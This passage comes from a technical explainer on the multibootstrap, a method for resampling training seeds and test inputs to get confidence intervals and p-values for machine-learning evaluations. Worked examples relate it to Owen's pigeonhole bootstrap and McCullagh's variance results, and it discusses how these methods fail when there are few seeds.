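| Mean of the prompt | 2.33 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The estimate $\hat\theta$ is 2. Now suppose that three draws from the seeds give A, A and C, and four draws from the prompts give 1, 1, 3 and 4. The resampled table is:

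| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Seed A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Seed C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

Its mean is $(3.50 + 3.50 + 2.25)/3 = 3.08$. This is well above 2 because the draw left out seed B and prompt 2, which have the smallest effects.

A computer would normally make 1,000 random draws, but this table is small enough to list every possible resample. There are 27 ordered draws of seeds and 256 of prompts, which give 6,912 equally likely resamples. Their means have a standard deviation of 0.57, and the 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 3.08, so the draw above is right at its upper end. Three seeds are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a reliable interval.

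### Why not draw the twelve cells separately?

A simpler bootstrap would ignore the rows and columns and draw 12 cells at random from the 12. In this example, the standard deviation of the resampled means would fall from 0.57 to 0.31, and the interval would shrink to roughly 1.4 to 2.6.

That interval is too narrow because the cells in a row are not independent. Seed B has low values on all four prompts, and a new study with different seeds might contain no run like it. Drawing whole rows leaves out seed B in 8 of every 27 resamples, or about 30%, while drawing single cells leaves it out in less than 1%. Nearly every resample of single cells therefore contains a similar mixture of the three runs, and the means barely reflect which runs the study happened to have.

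Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out the size of this error. Let $\sigma_S^2$, $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$ be the variances of the seed effects, the input effects and the interactions. For a complete table, the true variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{n_x} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_s n_x},$$

while drawing single cells gives an estimate close to

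$$\frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_I^2}{n_s n_x}.$$

The cell-by-cell method estimates the interaction term correctly, but its seed term is too small by a factor of $n_x$ and its input term is too small by a factor of $n_s$. With 25 runs and 10,000 test questions, it would capture one ten-thousandth of the variance from the seeds.

Owen was studying data on customers and products, such as a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings in which a typical rating shared its film with about 56,000 others. He recommended drawing rows and columns separately and keeping the cells where they meet, a method Peter McCullagh had examined in 2000. For a single condition and a complete table, the multibootstrap's resampling step is the same as Owen's, although Sellam and colleagues presented the multibootstrap as a new method. They added designs for comparing two conditions, a way to handle repeated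 fine-tuning, and a proof that covers training seeds and test inputs together.

### Drawing only the seeds or only the inputs

A researcher can also answer a narrower question by resampling only the seeds or only the prompts. In the example, resampling only the seeds gives a standard deviation of 0.47, which estimates how much the result would vary across other runs on these four prompts. Resampling only the prompts gives 0.31, which estimates how much it would vary if these three runs were tested on other prompts (the match with the cell-by-cell figure is a coincidence).

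Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate two quantities that a comparison of training methods might estimate. One is the difference between the methods on a particular test set, and the other is the difference over the whole population that the test items came from. The first is narrower, but it is sometimes the right one to estimate. The runs are then the only source of randomness, and their scores can go straight into an ordinary test. For the second, one method may also happen to suit these particular items. More runs will never remove that advantage, and the spread between runs gives no sign of it. Resampling the items accounts for it, provided that they are a random sample from the population. No resampling can account for the choice of benchmark, because only other benchmarks can show whether its questions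 are peculiar as a group.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) arrived at the same row-and-column scheme in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, which came out the same year as the MultiBERTs paper. They wanted to know how closely automatic scores for summaries track human ratings. Their rows were summarization systems, their columns were documents, and they recomputed a correlation in each repeat. They compared three versions of the bootstrap, drawing only systems, only documents, or both.

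To test the versions, they randomly split the systems and documents into two halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the other half's correlation. They did this 1,000 times for each of three datasets. For correlations between the systems' average scores, intervals from drawing both systems and documents contained the other half's correlation 82% to 98% of the time. Drawing only systems gave 76% to 81%, and drawing only documents gave 58% to 70%.

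Deutsch and colleagues compared these figures with a target of 95%, which is too high because the correlation in the second half is also a noisy estimate. If the errors are roughly normal, an exact 95% interval for the true value would contain a second, equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. By that standard, drawing both systems and documents gave intervals that were about right on one dataset and too wide on the other two. Drawing only systems came fairly close, while drawing only documents gave intervals that were clearly too narrow. The result still supports their main warning, because most evaluations resample only documents.

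### Three ways to compare

Most studies test whether one condition beats another. Let $f$ be the baseline and $f'$ the alternative, with expected scores $\theta_f$ and $\theta_{f'}$. We estimate $\delta = \theta_{f'} - \theta_f$ with $\hat\delta$, the difference between the two tables' means. Sellam and colleagues describe three designs, which differ in what the two conditions share.

| Design | Seeds in each repeat | Inputs in each repeat | Example |
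|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One draw, for the multi-seed condition only | One draw | MultiBERTs runs against the original BERT checkpoint |
| Paired | One draw, used for both conditions | One draw, used for both | The same runs after one and two million steps |
| Unpaired | A separate draw for each condition | One draw, used for both | Two architectures, each with its own runs |

A fixed baseline is a single number or model, such as the score from random guessing, one measurement of human performance, or a published checkpoint that nobody has retrained. The multibootstrap gives an interval for the multi-seed condition, and the researcher checks where the baseline falls relative to it. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of the reading-comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions, the MultiBERTs runs beat the original BERT checkpoint by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence.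 Sellam and colleagues offered this as support for the hypothesis that their procedure beats the original one, though they advise reading such comparisons conservatively. The interval doesn't account for how much the original recipe's results would vary, since there is only one run of it, so the analysis supports only the narrower claim that the MultiBERTs recipe beats that checkpoint on average.

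In a paired design, every run appears in both conditions. This suits any change researchers can make to an existing checkpoint, such as pruning attention heads or adding a stage of fine-tuning. The ablation example is also paired, because each cell compares one network with and without a head on the same prompt. When a repeat draws seed A twice, seed A counts twice in both conditions.

Pairing helps because runs that are strong in one condition tend to be strong in the other. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) explains this with the standard formula for the variance of a difference:

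$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

Suppose the three intact networks in the ablation example have average scores of 70, 60 and 65, and that after ablation they score 67, 59 and 63. The scores have variances of 25 and 16 and a covariance of 20, so the variance of the drop is $25 + 16 - 40 = 1$. Counting only variation between seeds, the average drop of 2 points has a standard error of 0.58 with three runs. If the researchers had ablated three other networks instead, they would have no covariance to subtract, and the standard error would be about 3.7, too large to detect a 2-point drop.

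The saving depends on a positive covariance, which a shared seed number does not guarantee. In Sellam and colleagues' paired examples, both conditions start from the same pretrained checkpoint and so share most of their training history. *When +1% Is Not Enough* instead trains both models from scratch under the same seed. If the change alters the architecture, the same seed may produce unrelated initial weights. Even with identical weights, Jordan's experiments suggest that a tiny change can make image classifiers differ as much as a new seed would. Pairing by seed number may then help little. Researchers can check by calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores.

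In an unpaired design, each condition has its own runs, and each repeat draws seeds separately for each condition. The correlation between the two sets of seeds cannot be estimated from the data, so the method assumes it is zero. If the true correlation is positive, this assumption makes the interval wider than necessary. The interval would be too narrow only if seeds that helped one condition hurt the other, which Sellam and colleagues consider unlikely.

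Both conditions are scored on the same resampled inputs, even when they don't share seeds. A hard question drawn twice lowers both conditions' scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), a study of models that label parts of spoken requests, follows the same rule. Each repeat draws one sample of test sentences and uses it for every seed and every model. The study accepts a claim only if it is supported by both this bootstrap and a separate interval based on the t distribution, which allows for the small number of seeds.

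### Several fine-tuning runs for each pretrained model

Studies of BERT's pretraining often fine-tune several models from each pretraining seed. Five fine-tuning runs for each of 25 pretraining seeds produce 125 models but only 25 independent outcomes of pretraining.

Sellam and colleagues resample pretraining seeds but not the fine-tuning runs within each seed. Each time they draw a seed, they average over all its fine-tuning runs. These averages already include the randomness of fine-tuning. If pretraining contributes a variance of $\sigma_P^2$ and each fine-tuning run adds $\sigma_F^2$, the average of five runs varies between pretraining seeds with variance $\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_F^2/5$. Resampling the averages reproduces both terms, so also resampling the fine-tuning runs would count some of the noise twice.

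Treating the 125 models as independent would repeat the mistake of drawing single cells. For one measure of gender bias, a correlation that averaged 0.45, Sellam and colleagues found that the averages for the 25 pretraining seeds varied by 0.11. When they ignored the pretraining seed and put the fine-tuned models into random groups of five, the group averages varied by only 0.05. An analysis that counted 125 independent models would therefore have reported less than half the correct standard error.

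Fine-tuning runs are the right unit to resample when the claim concerns particular checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned five of the pretrained models 25 times each, and one of them, seed 1, seemed unusual. Its average bias was 0.571, against 0.368 for seed 0 (p = 0.009 in an unpaired comparison). The comparison resampled only fine-tuning seeds, so the result applies to those two checkpoints and doesn't estimate how much pretraining runs vary. The researchers also chose seed 1 after seeing that it was unusual, so the p-value overstates the evidence somewhat.

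### Metrics that are not simple averages

Some measures have no value for a single input. One is the AUROC, which Knopov and Shvai use to measure how well a model's scores separate two classes of items. To calculate it, a researcher pairs every item in the first class with every item in the second. If the item from the second class scores higher in $W$ of the $N$ pairs, and the two items tie in $T$ of them, then

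$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{W + T/2}{N}.$$

Every item takes part in many pairs, so it has no score of its own to put in its cell. The algorithm needs only a small change. The researcher stores each network's predictions instead of scores, and in each repeat calculates the metric from the drawn inputs, separately for each drawn seed. The mean over these seeds is $\hat\theta^*$. Sellam and colleagues' published sample code works this way and accepts any function of predictions and correct answers.

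Sellam and colleagues say the method applies to any metric that behaves like an average once the test set is large. Besides AUROC, they name BLEU, which scores translations by their overlap with a reference, and expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The best score among all the seeds does not behave like an average. No resample can contain a better run than the best one in the table, so resampling gives almost no information about how much better another seed might have scored.

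### The p-value rule

An interval shows which values of $\delta$ are plausible. For researchers who also want a test, Sellam and colleagues take as the null hypothesis that the alternative is no better than the baseline:

$$H_0: \delta \le 0.$$

Their p-value is the share of resampled differences $\hat\delta^*$ that fall below zero. If 30 of 1,000 are negative, then $p = 0.03$.

This share works as a p-value only if the errors are roughly symmetrical, because a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, while the resamples center on the observed difference. Suppose that the observed difference is 0.007. A resampled difference is negative when it is more than 0.007 below the observed one. If errors of this size are equally common in both directions, the share of negative resampled differences also estimates how often a study would overestimate the difference by more than 0.007. When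 the true difference is zero, that is how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large as the observed one. An interval read straight from the sorted means requires the same symmetry.

Sellam and colleagues used the rule to test whether BERT improves when pretraining runs for two million steps instead of one million. They had checkpoints at both step counts for five runs, so the comparison was paired. They used 1,000 resamples for each task.

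| Task | Accuracy after 1M steps | Accuracy after 2M steps | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.837 | 0.844 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| RTE (the same question, smaller dataset) | 0.644 | 0.655 | 0.011 | 0.141 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.861 | 0.860 | −0.001 | 0.564 |

On MNLI, the resampled scores for one and two million steps overlapped a great deal, but within each resample, two million steps almost always scored higher. An unpaired analysis of the same scores would have looked much less conclusive. The average gain was larger on RTE, but two million steps scored lower in about one resample in seven.

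The results for RTE and MRPC don't show that longer training makes no difference, because a high p-value can also come from too little data. To support a claim of no difference, Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then claims equivalence only if a confidence interval for $\delta$ lies entirely within it. This can require many more runs than usual. In one comparison with two runs per method, the AUROC scores differed by only 0.006, but Knopov and Shvai calculated that showing equivalence within 0.01 would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

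The rule is also uninformative with few seeds. In the ablation table, no cell is negative, so no resample can have a negative mean and the p-value is exactly zero, which is more confidence than three training runs can justify.

Deutsch and colleagues preferred a permutation test to a bootstrap for deciding whether one metric is better than another. Their test swaps the two metrics' scores at random, separately in each cell, and counts how often the shuffled data give a larger difference than the real data. In a simulation with a built-in difference, it detected the difference more often than the bootstrap did, but the simulation did not measure false alarms. Swapping single cells also has the same weakness as drawing single cells. If an intervention helps some runs and harms others, the scores in a row all rise or fall together, so a permutation test for a table of seeds should swap whole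 rows.

### Theorem 1 and why it holds

Sellam and colleagues support the method with a proof, which they call Theorem 1. It assumes that the seeds are independent draws from one distribution, that the inputs are independent draws from another, and that the two sets of draws have nothing to do with each other. The metric must have a finite variance, which is always true of accuracy. Finally, the numbers of seeds and inputs must grow together in a fixed proportion. Let $n = n_s + n_x$ be their total and $p_s = n_s/n$ the share that are seeds. Then, as $n$ grows, the real error $\sqrt{n}(\hat\theta - \theta)$ and the resampled error $\sqrt{n}(\hat\theta^* - \hat\theta)$ both approach the same normal distribution, with mean zero and variance

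$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{p_s} + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{1 - p_s}.$$

If the table is large enough, resampled means scatter around the observed mean the way the results of real repeated studies would scatter around the true value. The symmetry of the normal distribution also justifies the p-value rule.

Real test sets often violate the assumption that inputs are independent. SQuAD, for example, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The natural remedy is to resample whole passages rather than individual questions.

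Standard bootstrap theory does not cover the table, because cells in the same row share a seed and cells in the same column share an input. The proof deals with this by splitting the error into parts that do consist of independent pieces. Let $q(x, y)$ be the average score on one input over all possible seeds, which measures how easy that input is. Then

$$\hat\theta - \theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s} L(S_j) - \theta}_{\text{seed part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} q(X_i, Y_i) - \theta}_{\text{input part}} + R.$$

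The seed part depends only on which runs are in the study, and the input part depends only on which inputs are in it. The remainder $R$ is the average of all the interactions.

The remainder $R$ shrinks much faster than the seed and input parts. Its standard deviation is $\sigma_I/\sqrt{n_s n_x}$, compared with $\sigma_S/\sqrt{n_s}$ for the seed part and $\sigma_X/\sqrt{n_x}$ for the input part. Quadrupling both the number of seeds and the number of inputs therefore halves the standard deviations of the seed and input parts but cuts that of the remainder to a quarter. To prove that the remainder becomes negligible, Sellam and colleagues bound its variance and apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a small variance can be far from its mean. Even in the small ablation table, seeds account for 68% of the variance of the resampled means, prompts for 30% and interactions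 for only 3%.

The next step splits the resampled error in the same way. A resample can be described by how many times each seed and each prompt was drawn. In the worked example, seeds A, B and C have counts of 2, 0 and 1, and the four prompts have counts of 2, 0, 1 and 1. Each cell's weight is the product of its two counts, so the value for seed A on prompt 1 enters the mean four times. The counts are not quite independent, because the seed counts must add up to three, so drawing A more often leaves fewer draws for the others. Sellam and colleagues replace them with independent Poisson counts that average one and show that the replacement makes no difference in the limit. This lets them show that the interactions between the counts also become negligible.

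The remainder on each side is an average over independent seeds plus an average over independent inputs. By the central limit theorem, such averages approach a normal distribution, and a version of the theorem for randomly weighted data gives the same limit for the resamples. Because seeds and inputs are independent of each other, the variances of the two averages add, which gives the formula for $\sigma^2$.

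The theorem doesn't establish how quickly the approximation error shrinks. Sellam and colleagues suspected that it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but found this difficult to prove. A test set can contain thousands of inputs, but their largest comparison used 25 pretraining seeds, and their comparison of one and two million steps used five.

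## What statistical theory guarantees, and where it fails

Unlike Theorem 1, the formulas from earlier statistical work on the same resampling scheme apply to tables of any size, including those with only a few seeds.

### The pigeonhole bootstrap

Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap resamples the rows and columns of a table, and the sample code of Sellam and colleagues draws seeds and test examples in the same way. For accuracy, or any other metric that is a simple average over a complete table, the resampled means have the same distribution under both procedures, so any theorem about one applies to the other.

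The name comes from a sampling model that Cornfield and Tukey published in 1956, which drew rows and columns without replacement. The bootstrap version dates from 1987 at the latest. Brennan, Harris and Hanson used it that year on educational tests, resampling both the students and the questions, according to *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data* (Owen and Eckles, 2011). A suite of trained models answering a benchmark gives the same kind of table, with models in place of students.

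Paired comparisons fit too. Subtracting one condition's table from the other's leaves a single table of differences, and everything below applies to it.

### The variance of the mean

To keep the formulas short, let $R$ be the number of seeds (the table's rows) and $C$ the number of inputs (its columns). The measurement for seed $i$ on input $j$ is

$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average that the study wants to estimate, $a_i$ is the seed effect, $b_j$ is the input effect and $e_{ij}$ is the interaction. The effects average zero and have variances $\sigma_S^2$, $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$. Averaging over the whole table gives

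$$\bar X = \mu + \frac{1}{R}\sum_i a_i + \frac{1}{C}\sum_j b_j + \frac{1}{RC}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}.$$

The three sums are uncorrelated, so their variances add, which gives the same formula as before:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{RC}.$$

Menzel (2018), in *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions*, shows that any table with independently drawn rows and columns can be written in the form of this model, so it is less restrictive than it looks. The proof of Theorem 1 splits the error in the same way. The interactions are uncorrelated with each other but may still be dependent.

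Suppose that runs differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, inputs with one of 10 and interactions with one of 20, so the variances are 4, 100 and 400. With 10 seeds and 400 inputs,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{4}{10} + \frac{100}{400} + \frac{400}{4000} = 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.75,$$

and the standard error is 0.87 points. The seeds contribute less than 1% of the variance of a single cell but more than half the variance of the mean.

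### Counting the interaction three times

In *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000), McCullagh worked out the variance that drawing rows and columns, as the multibootstrap does, reports on average for a complete table:

$$\frac{R-1}{R}\cdot\frac{\sigma_S^2}{R} + \frac{C-1}{C}\cdot\frac{\sigma_X^2}{C} + \frac{3RC-2R-2C+1}{RC}\cdot\frac{\sigma_I^2}{RC}.$$

The table applies this formula to the example, together with the earlier one for drawing single cells:

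| Source of variance | True value | Drawing single cells | Multibootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.360 |
| Inputs | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.249 |
| Interactions | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.280 |
| Total | 0.750 | 0.126 | 0.889 |

If the errors are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval from single cells would contain the true value only about 58% of the time. The multibootstrap's interval would be about 9% too wide.

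The multibootstrap's intervals are too wide because its variance estimate includes the interaction term nearly three times. A run's observed mean includes its seed effect and the average of its $C$ interactions, so the run means have variance $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_I^2/C$. Resampling the rows contributes this variance divided by $R$, which includes the full interaction term, $\sigma_I^2/(RC)$. Resampling the columns adds the term again for the same reason. The third copy comes from the combined effect of resampling rows and columns on individual cells.

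Owen extended the result to tables with missing cells, as when some checkpoints lack results for some inputs, and to tables where some rows, columns or cells vary more than others, as when some runs are more erratic. In *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order* (2012), Owen and Eckles call the scheme "mildly conservative", meaning it tends to overstate the variance somewhat. With two factors, the overstatement is at most about threefold, and it approaches that only when interactions dominate the variance of the mean.

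The inflation grows with the number of crossed factors. Owen and Eckles show that the bootstrap multiplies the variance from an interaction among $k$ factors by roughly $2^k - 1$. Resampling seeds, questions and prompt wordings therefore counts the variance from two-way interactions about three times and from the three-way interaction about seven times. Fine-tuning runs do not add a crossed factor, because each belongs to a single pretraining seed and the multibootstrap averages over them.

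### Too narrow with few seeds

The seed part of the bootstrap variance is instead too small, averaging $(R-1)/R$ of its true value, because the resamples scatter around the mean of the observed runs, which is closer to those runs than the true mean is. Suppose the example has only five seeds and no interaction. The true variance is $4/5 + 100/400 = 1.05$, but the multibootstrap gives about $0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89$ on average.

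Whether the multibootstrap is too wide or too narrow depends on which error is larger. With many inputs, subtracting the true variance from McCullagh's formula shows that it is too narrow when

$$\sigma_S^2 > \frac{2(R-1)\,\sigma_I^2}{C}.$$

In the example with ten seeds, the two errors cancel at about 1,800 inputs. The interval is too wide with 400 inputs and slightly too narrow with 10,000. With 10,000 inputs, the reported variance is 18% too small for five seeds and 2% too small for 25.

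Calling the multibootstrap "mildly conservative" is misleading for many seed suites. Owen had film ratings in mind, with thousands of rows and columns, and his proof requires both numbers to be large. A typical suite has thousands of test examples (columns) but only a handful of seeds (rows), so the multibootstrap will tend to be overconfident if the seed effect is not negligible.

### Why no resampling scheme is exact

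A direct formula avoids both errors. It uses three mean squares, which measure the variation between runs, between inputs and in what is left over:

$$MS_S = \frac{C}{R-1}\sum_i(\bar X_{i\cdot} - \bar X)^2, \qquad MS_X = \frac{R}{C-1}\sum_j(\bar X_{\cdot j} - \bar X)^2,$$

$$MS_I = \frac{1}{(R-1)(C-1)}\sum_{i,j}(X_{ij} - \bar X_{i\cdot} - \bar X_{\cdot j} + \bar X)^2.$$

Here $\bar X_{i\cdot}$ is the mean of run $i$ and $\bar X_{\cdot j}$ is the mean of input $j$. On average, $MS_S$ equals $C\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_I^2$, $MS_X$ equals $R\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_I^2$, and $MS_I$ equals $\sigma_I^2$. Adding the first two counts the interaction twice, so an unbiased estimate has to subtract it once:

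$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar X) = \frac{MS_S + MS_X - MS_I}{RC}.$$

In the earlier table of ablation effects, with three seeds and four prompts, the mean squares are 4 for seeds, 1.56 for prompts and 0.22 for the residual. The estimated variance of the mean effect is therefore 0.44, which gives a standard error of 0.67. The multibootstrap's standard error is 0.57.

The subtraction is also why no ordinary bootstrap can match this formula. Suppose two runs are tested on two questions, and each run answers a different one correctly. Both runs and both questions average 0.5, so $MS_S$ and $MS_X$ are zero, while $MS_I$ is 1. The formula gives a variance of −0.25, but a bootstrap variance measures the spread of real numbers, so it cannot be negative.

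McCullagh proved that no ordinary bootstrap can consistently estimate the variance of the table's mean, that is, approach the right answer as the table grows, whatever the three variances are. An ordinary bootstrap chooses cells at random, regardless of their values. Each resampled mean is therefore a weighted sum of the original cells, and the variance of these means is a quadratic function of the cells that is never negative. If the order of the rows and columns carries no information, a quadratic estimator that ignores this order must be a combination of four quantities: the squared overall mean and the sums of squares for rows, columns and interactions. McCullagh showed that any consistent combination of these must be negative for some tables. An estimator that treats rows unequally can't be both consistent and never negative either, because averaging it over all possible orders would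 produce a symmetric estimator with both properties.

McCullagh's proof rules out a bootstrap that works for every possible set of variances, but it doesn't show that the multibootstrap fails for a typical set. If the seed or input effects have a fixed, positive variance, the interaction term becomes negligible in a large table and the multibootstrap is consistent. The proof also doesn't cover schemes that adjust the resampling to the data.

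Another possible correction Owen mentions is to subtract twice the single-cell variance from the row-and-column variance. This works for sparse tables, where most cells are missing. In the complete-table example, it would overcorrect, giving about 0.64 instead of 0.75.

### More seeds or more inputs?

As the number of inputs grows, the second and third terms of the variance shrink toward zero but the first doesn't change, so the standard error can never fall below $\sigma_S/\sqrt{R}$. The table shows the true standard error in the running example for different numbers of seeds and inputs.

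| Seeds | Inputs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 2.03 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.00 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.66 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.63 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 0.36 |

In a study with ten seeds, increasing the test set from 400 to 4,000 inputs reduces the standard error considerably. After that, even an unlimited test set would reduce it by only another 4%, while using 40 seeds would cut it almost in half.

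The best use of a budget depends on whether the runs already exist. With a public suite, the main cost is evaluation, and a budget of $N$ evaluations fixes the product $RC$. The interaction term is then the same for every split, and minimizing the other two terms gives

$$R = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_X}, \qquad C = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\sigma_X}{\sigma_S}.$$

For 4,000 evaluations in the example, the best split is about 13 seeds and 316 inputs. For 4 million, the best split would use 400 seeds, far more than any public suite has for one recipe, so a well-funded evaluation should use every available run, then add inputs until adding more makes little difference.

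If researchers have to train the models themselves, a new seed costs far more than a new test input. It therefore makes sense to add inputs until $\sigma_X^2/C + \sigma_I^2/(RC)$ is much smaller than $\sigma_S^2/R$, and then spend the rest of the budget on seeds. A pilot study can provide rough estimates of the variances. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation between seeds can easily be off by a third.

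Adding test examples sometimes improves precision more than adding seeds. Jordan estimated that the true accuracy of well-trained image classifiers varied between runs by only 0.033 percentage points on ordinary test images. The usual sampling error on 10,000 such images is about 0.23 points, so even a study with one run would gain more from additional images than from additional runs. The relevant $\sigma_S$ also depends on the question; in a paired comparison, it is the standard deviation of the differences between conditions, which may be much smaller than that of the scores.

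### Five seeds and a p-value of zero

The multibootstrap gave a p-value of exactly zero for the ablation table with three seeds. The same happens in a paired study with five runs when the intervention raises the average score in every run and the test set is so large that resampling the inputs barely changes each run's average.

An exact sign test gives a more realistic figure. If the intervention did nothing, and each run were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go up with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, or about 0.031. This is the smallest one-sided p-value the test can give with five seeds. The smallest two-sided value is 1/16, so a two-sided sign test with five seeds cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

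At least one in 32 studies of a useless intervention would therefore produce a bootstrap p-value of zero under these conditions. Sellam and colleagues compared one and two million training steps using five runs and got p < 0.001 on MNLI. The improvement may well be real, but the direction of the change in five runs can only support a p-value down to 1/32, or about 0.031. Any smaller value depends on the sizes of the differences and on assumptions about their distribution.

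Bootstrap intervals have a similar problem. With three seeds and a very large test set, the 95% interval runs from the lowest run to the highest, because one resample in 27 consists entirely of the lowest run and one in 27 entirely of the highest. The interval misses the true value whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if each run is equally likely to land above or below it. The other coverage figures below are approximate and assume normally distributed run means and enough test inputs that only variation between seeds matters.

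| Seeds | Actual coverage of a 95% bootstrap interval | Multiplier in a 95% t interval | Smallest one-sided sign-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 93% | 2.06 | 0.00000003 |

Menzel's simulations are consistent with this. When the data had real row and column effects, a 5%-level test using the plain pigeonhole bootstrap rejected a true null hypothesis 8.8% of the time with ten rows and ten columns, and 5.8% of the time with 100 of each.

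### Remedies and what they assume

A sign-flip test is a good first choice for paired differences. The researcher calculates one average difference per run, then tries every combination of plus and minus signs on those differences. The p-value is the fraction of combinations whose mean is at least as large as the observed one. Unlike the sign test, this test uses the sizes of the differences, which must be independent and symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. With $R$ runs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^R$, the same as for the sign test.

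A t interval on the run means is just as simple. Its half-width is the standard deviation of the run means, divided by $\sqrt{R}$ and multiplied by a number that allows for the uncertainty in that standard deviation. The interval assumes that the run means are independent and roughly normal, which is hard to check with five runs and clearly wrong if one of them has failed. In the ablation example, the run means of 3, 1 and 2 give an interval from −0.48 to 4.48, which includes zero. The multibootstrap's interval, from 0.83 to 3.08, excluded it.

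Sign-flip tests and t intervals both treat the inputs as fixed. They include the interaction, because it affects the run means, but omit the input term $\sigma_X^2/C$. This omission matters little with thousands of varied inputs. With a small test set, a cautious analyst can combine the standard error from the mean-square formula with the t multiplier for $R-1$ degrees of freedom. For the ablation example, this widens the interval to [−0.87, 4.87].

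Mixed models estimate the seed and input variances along with the effect of interest. They can handle missing cells and additional variables, such as question length, but the standard versions assume normally distributed effects. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the seed variance $\sigma_S^2$, even with a mixed model.

Humphrey and Swingley (2018), in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, combine a mixed model with a bootstrap. They found that resampling several factors at once made their intervals too wide, so they resample only the factor with the most levels. Doing the same with a seed suite would be risky, because the factor with the most levels is almost always the inputs. The bootstrap would then leave out the variation between runs, which any claim about a training procedure must account for.

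A studentized bootstrap keeps the multibootstrap's draws but changes what it records. In each resample it divides the error by a standard error $s^*$ calculated from that same resample:

$$t^* = \frac{\bar X^* - \bar X}{s^*}.$$

The percentiles of $t^*$, multiplied by the standard error of the original table, give the interval. McCullagh showed that this corrects the main error in the scale if $s$ is a consistent standard error, such as one from the mean-square formula, because the numerator and denominator are then too large or too small together. In Menzel's simulation with ten rows and columns, studentizing reduced the false rejection rate from 8.8% to 7.1%. The method needs an approximately normal mean and enough seeds for a stable $s^*$. With three seeds, one resample in nine repeats a single run three times and so has no variation between runs.

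### When the seed and input effects vanish

The remaining failure occurs when no run is better overall and no input is easier overall, leaving only interactions between runs and inputs. Sellam and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the limiting variance $\sigma^2$ is positive, but their proof builds it from a seed part and an input part, which are both zero in this case. The theorem would need an extra condition to exclude it. When $\sigma^2$ is zero, the real error and the resampled error both shrink to zero on the theorem's scale, which doesn't show that they are the same size.

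When only the interaction remains, the multibootstrap overstates the variance about threefold in a large table, which makes its intervals about 73% too wide. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 0.07% of the time, so the danger is missing a real effect. Menzel found false positive rates of 0.3% for a table of ten rows and columns and 0.1% for larger ones.

A paired comparison can come close to this case when the intervention does nothing. If the two conditions perform equally well on every input, averaged over seeds, the table of differences has no input effects. If no run gains or loses overall either, the only differences left are individual answers that happened to flip. A high multibootstrap p-value is then especially weak evidence that the intervention has no effect.

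Interactions can also follow a pattern. Suppose runs differ in how much they rely on shared words, the shortcut that HANS was designed to detect, and this reliance helps on some questions and hurts on others. Let $\alpha_i$ be run $i$'s reliance relative to the average run, and let $\gamma_j$ be how much reliance helps on question $j$. The interaction is then $\alpha_i\gamma_j$. If help and harm balance out, no run is better overall and no question is easier overall, but cells for the same run or the same question still share a factor. The mean of the table is the average $\alpha$ multiplied by the average $\gamma$. Even in a large table, this product does not follow a normal distribution, so intervals that assume one can be wrong.

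Menzel used this model to prove that no method can estimate the distribution of the mean reliably in every case. Let $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both have a variance of 1, and suppose that the shortcut helps very slightly on average, by $m/\sqrt{C}$. The variance of the table's mean is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1+m^2}{RC}.$$

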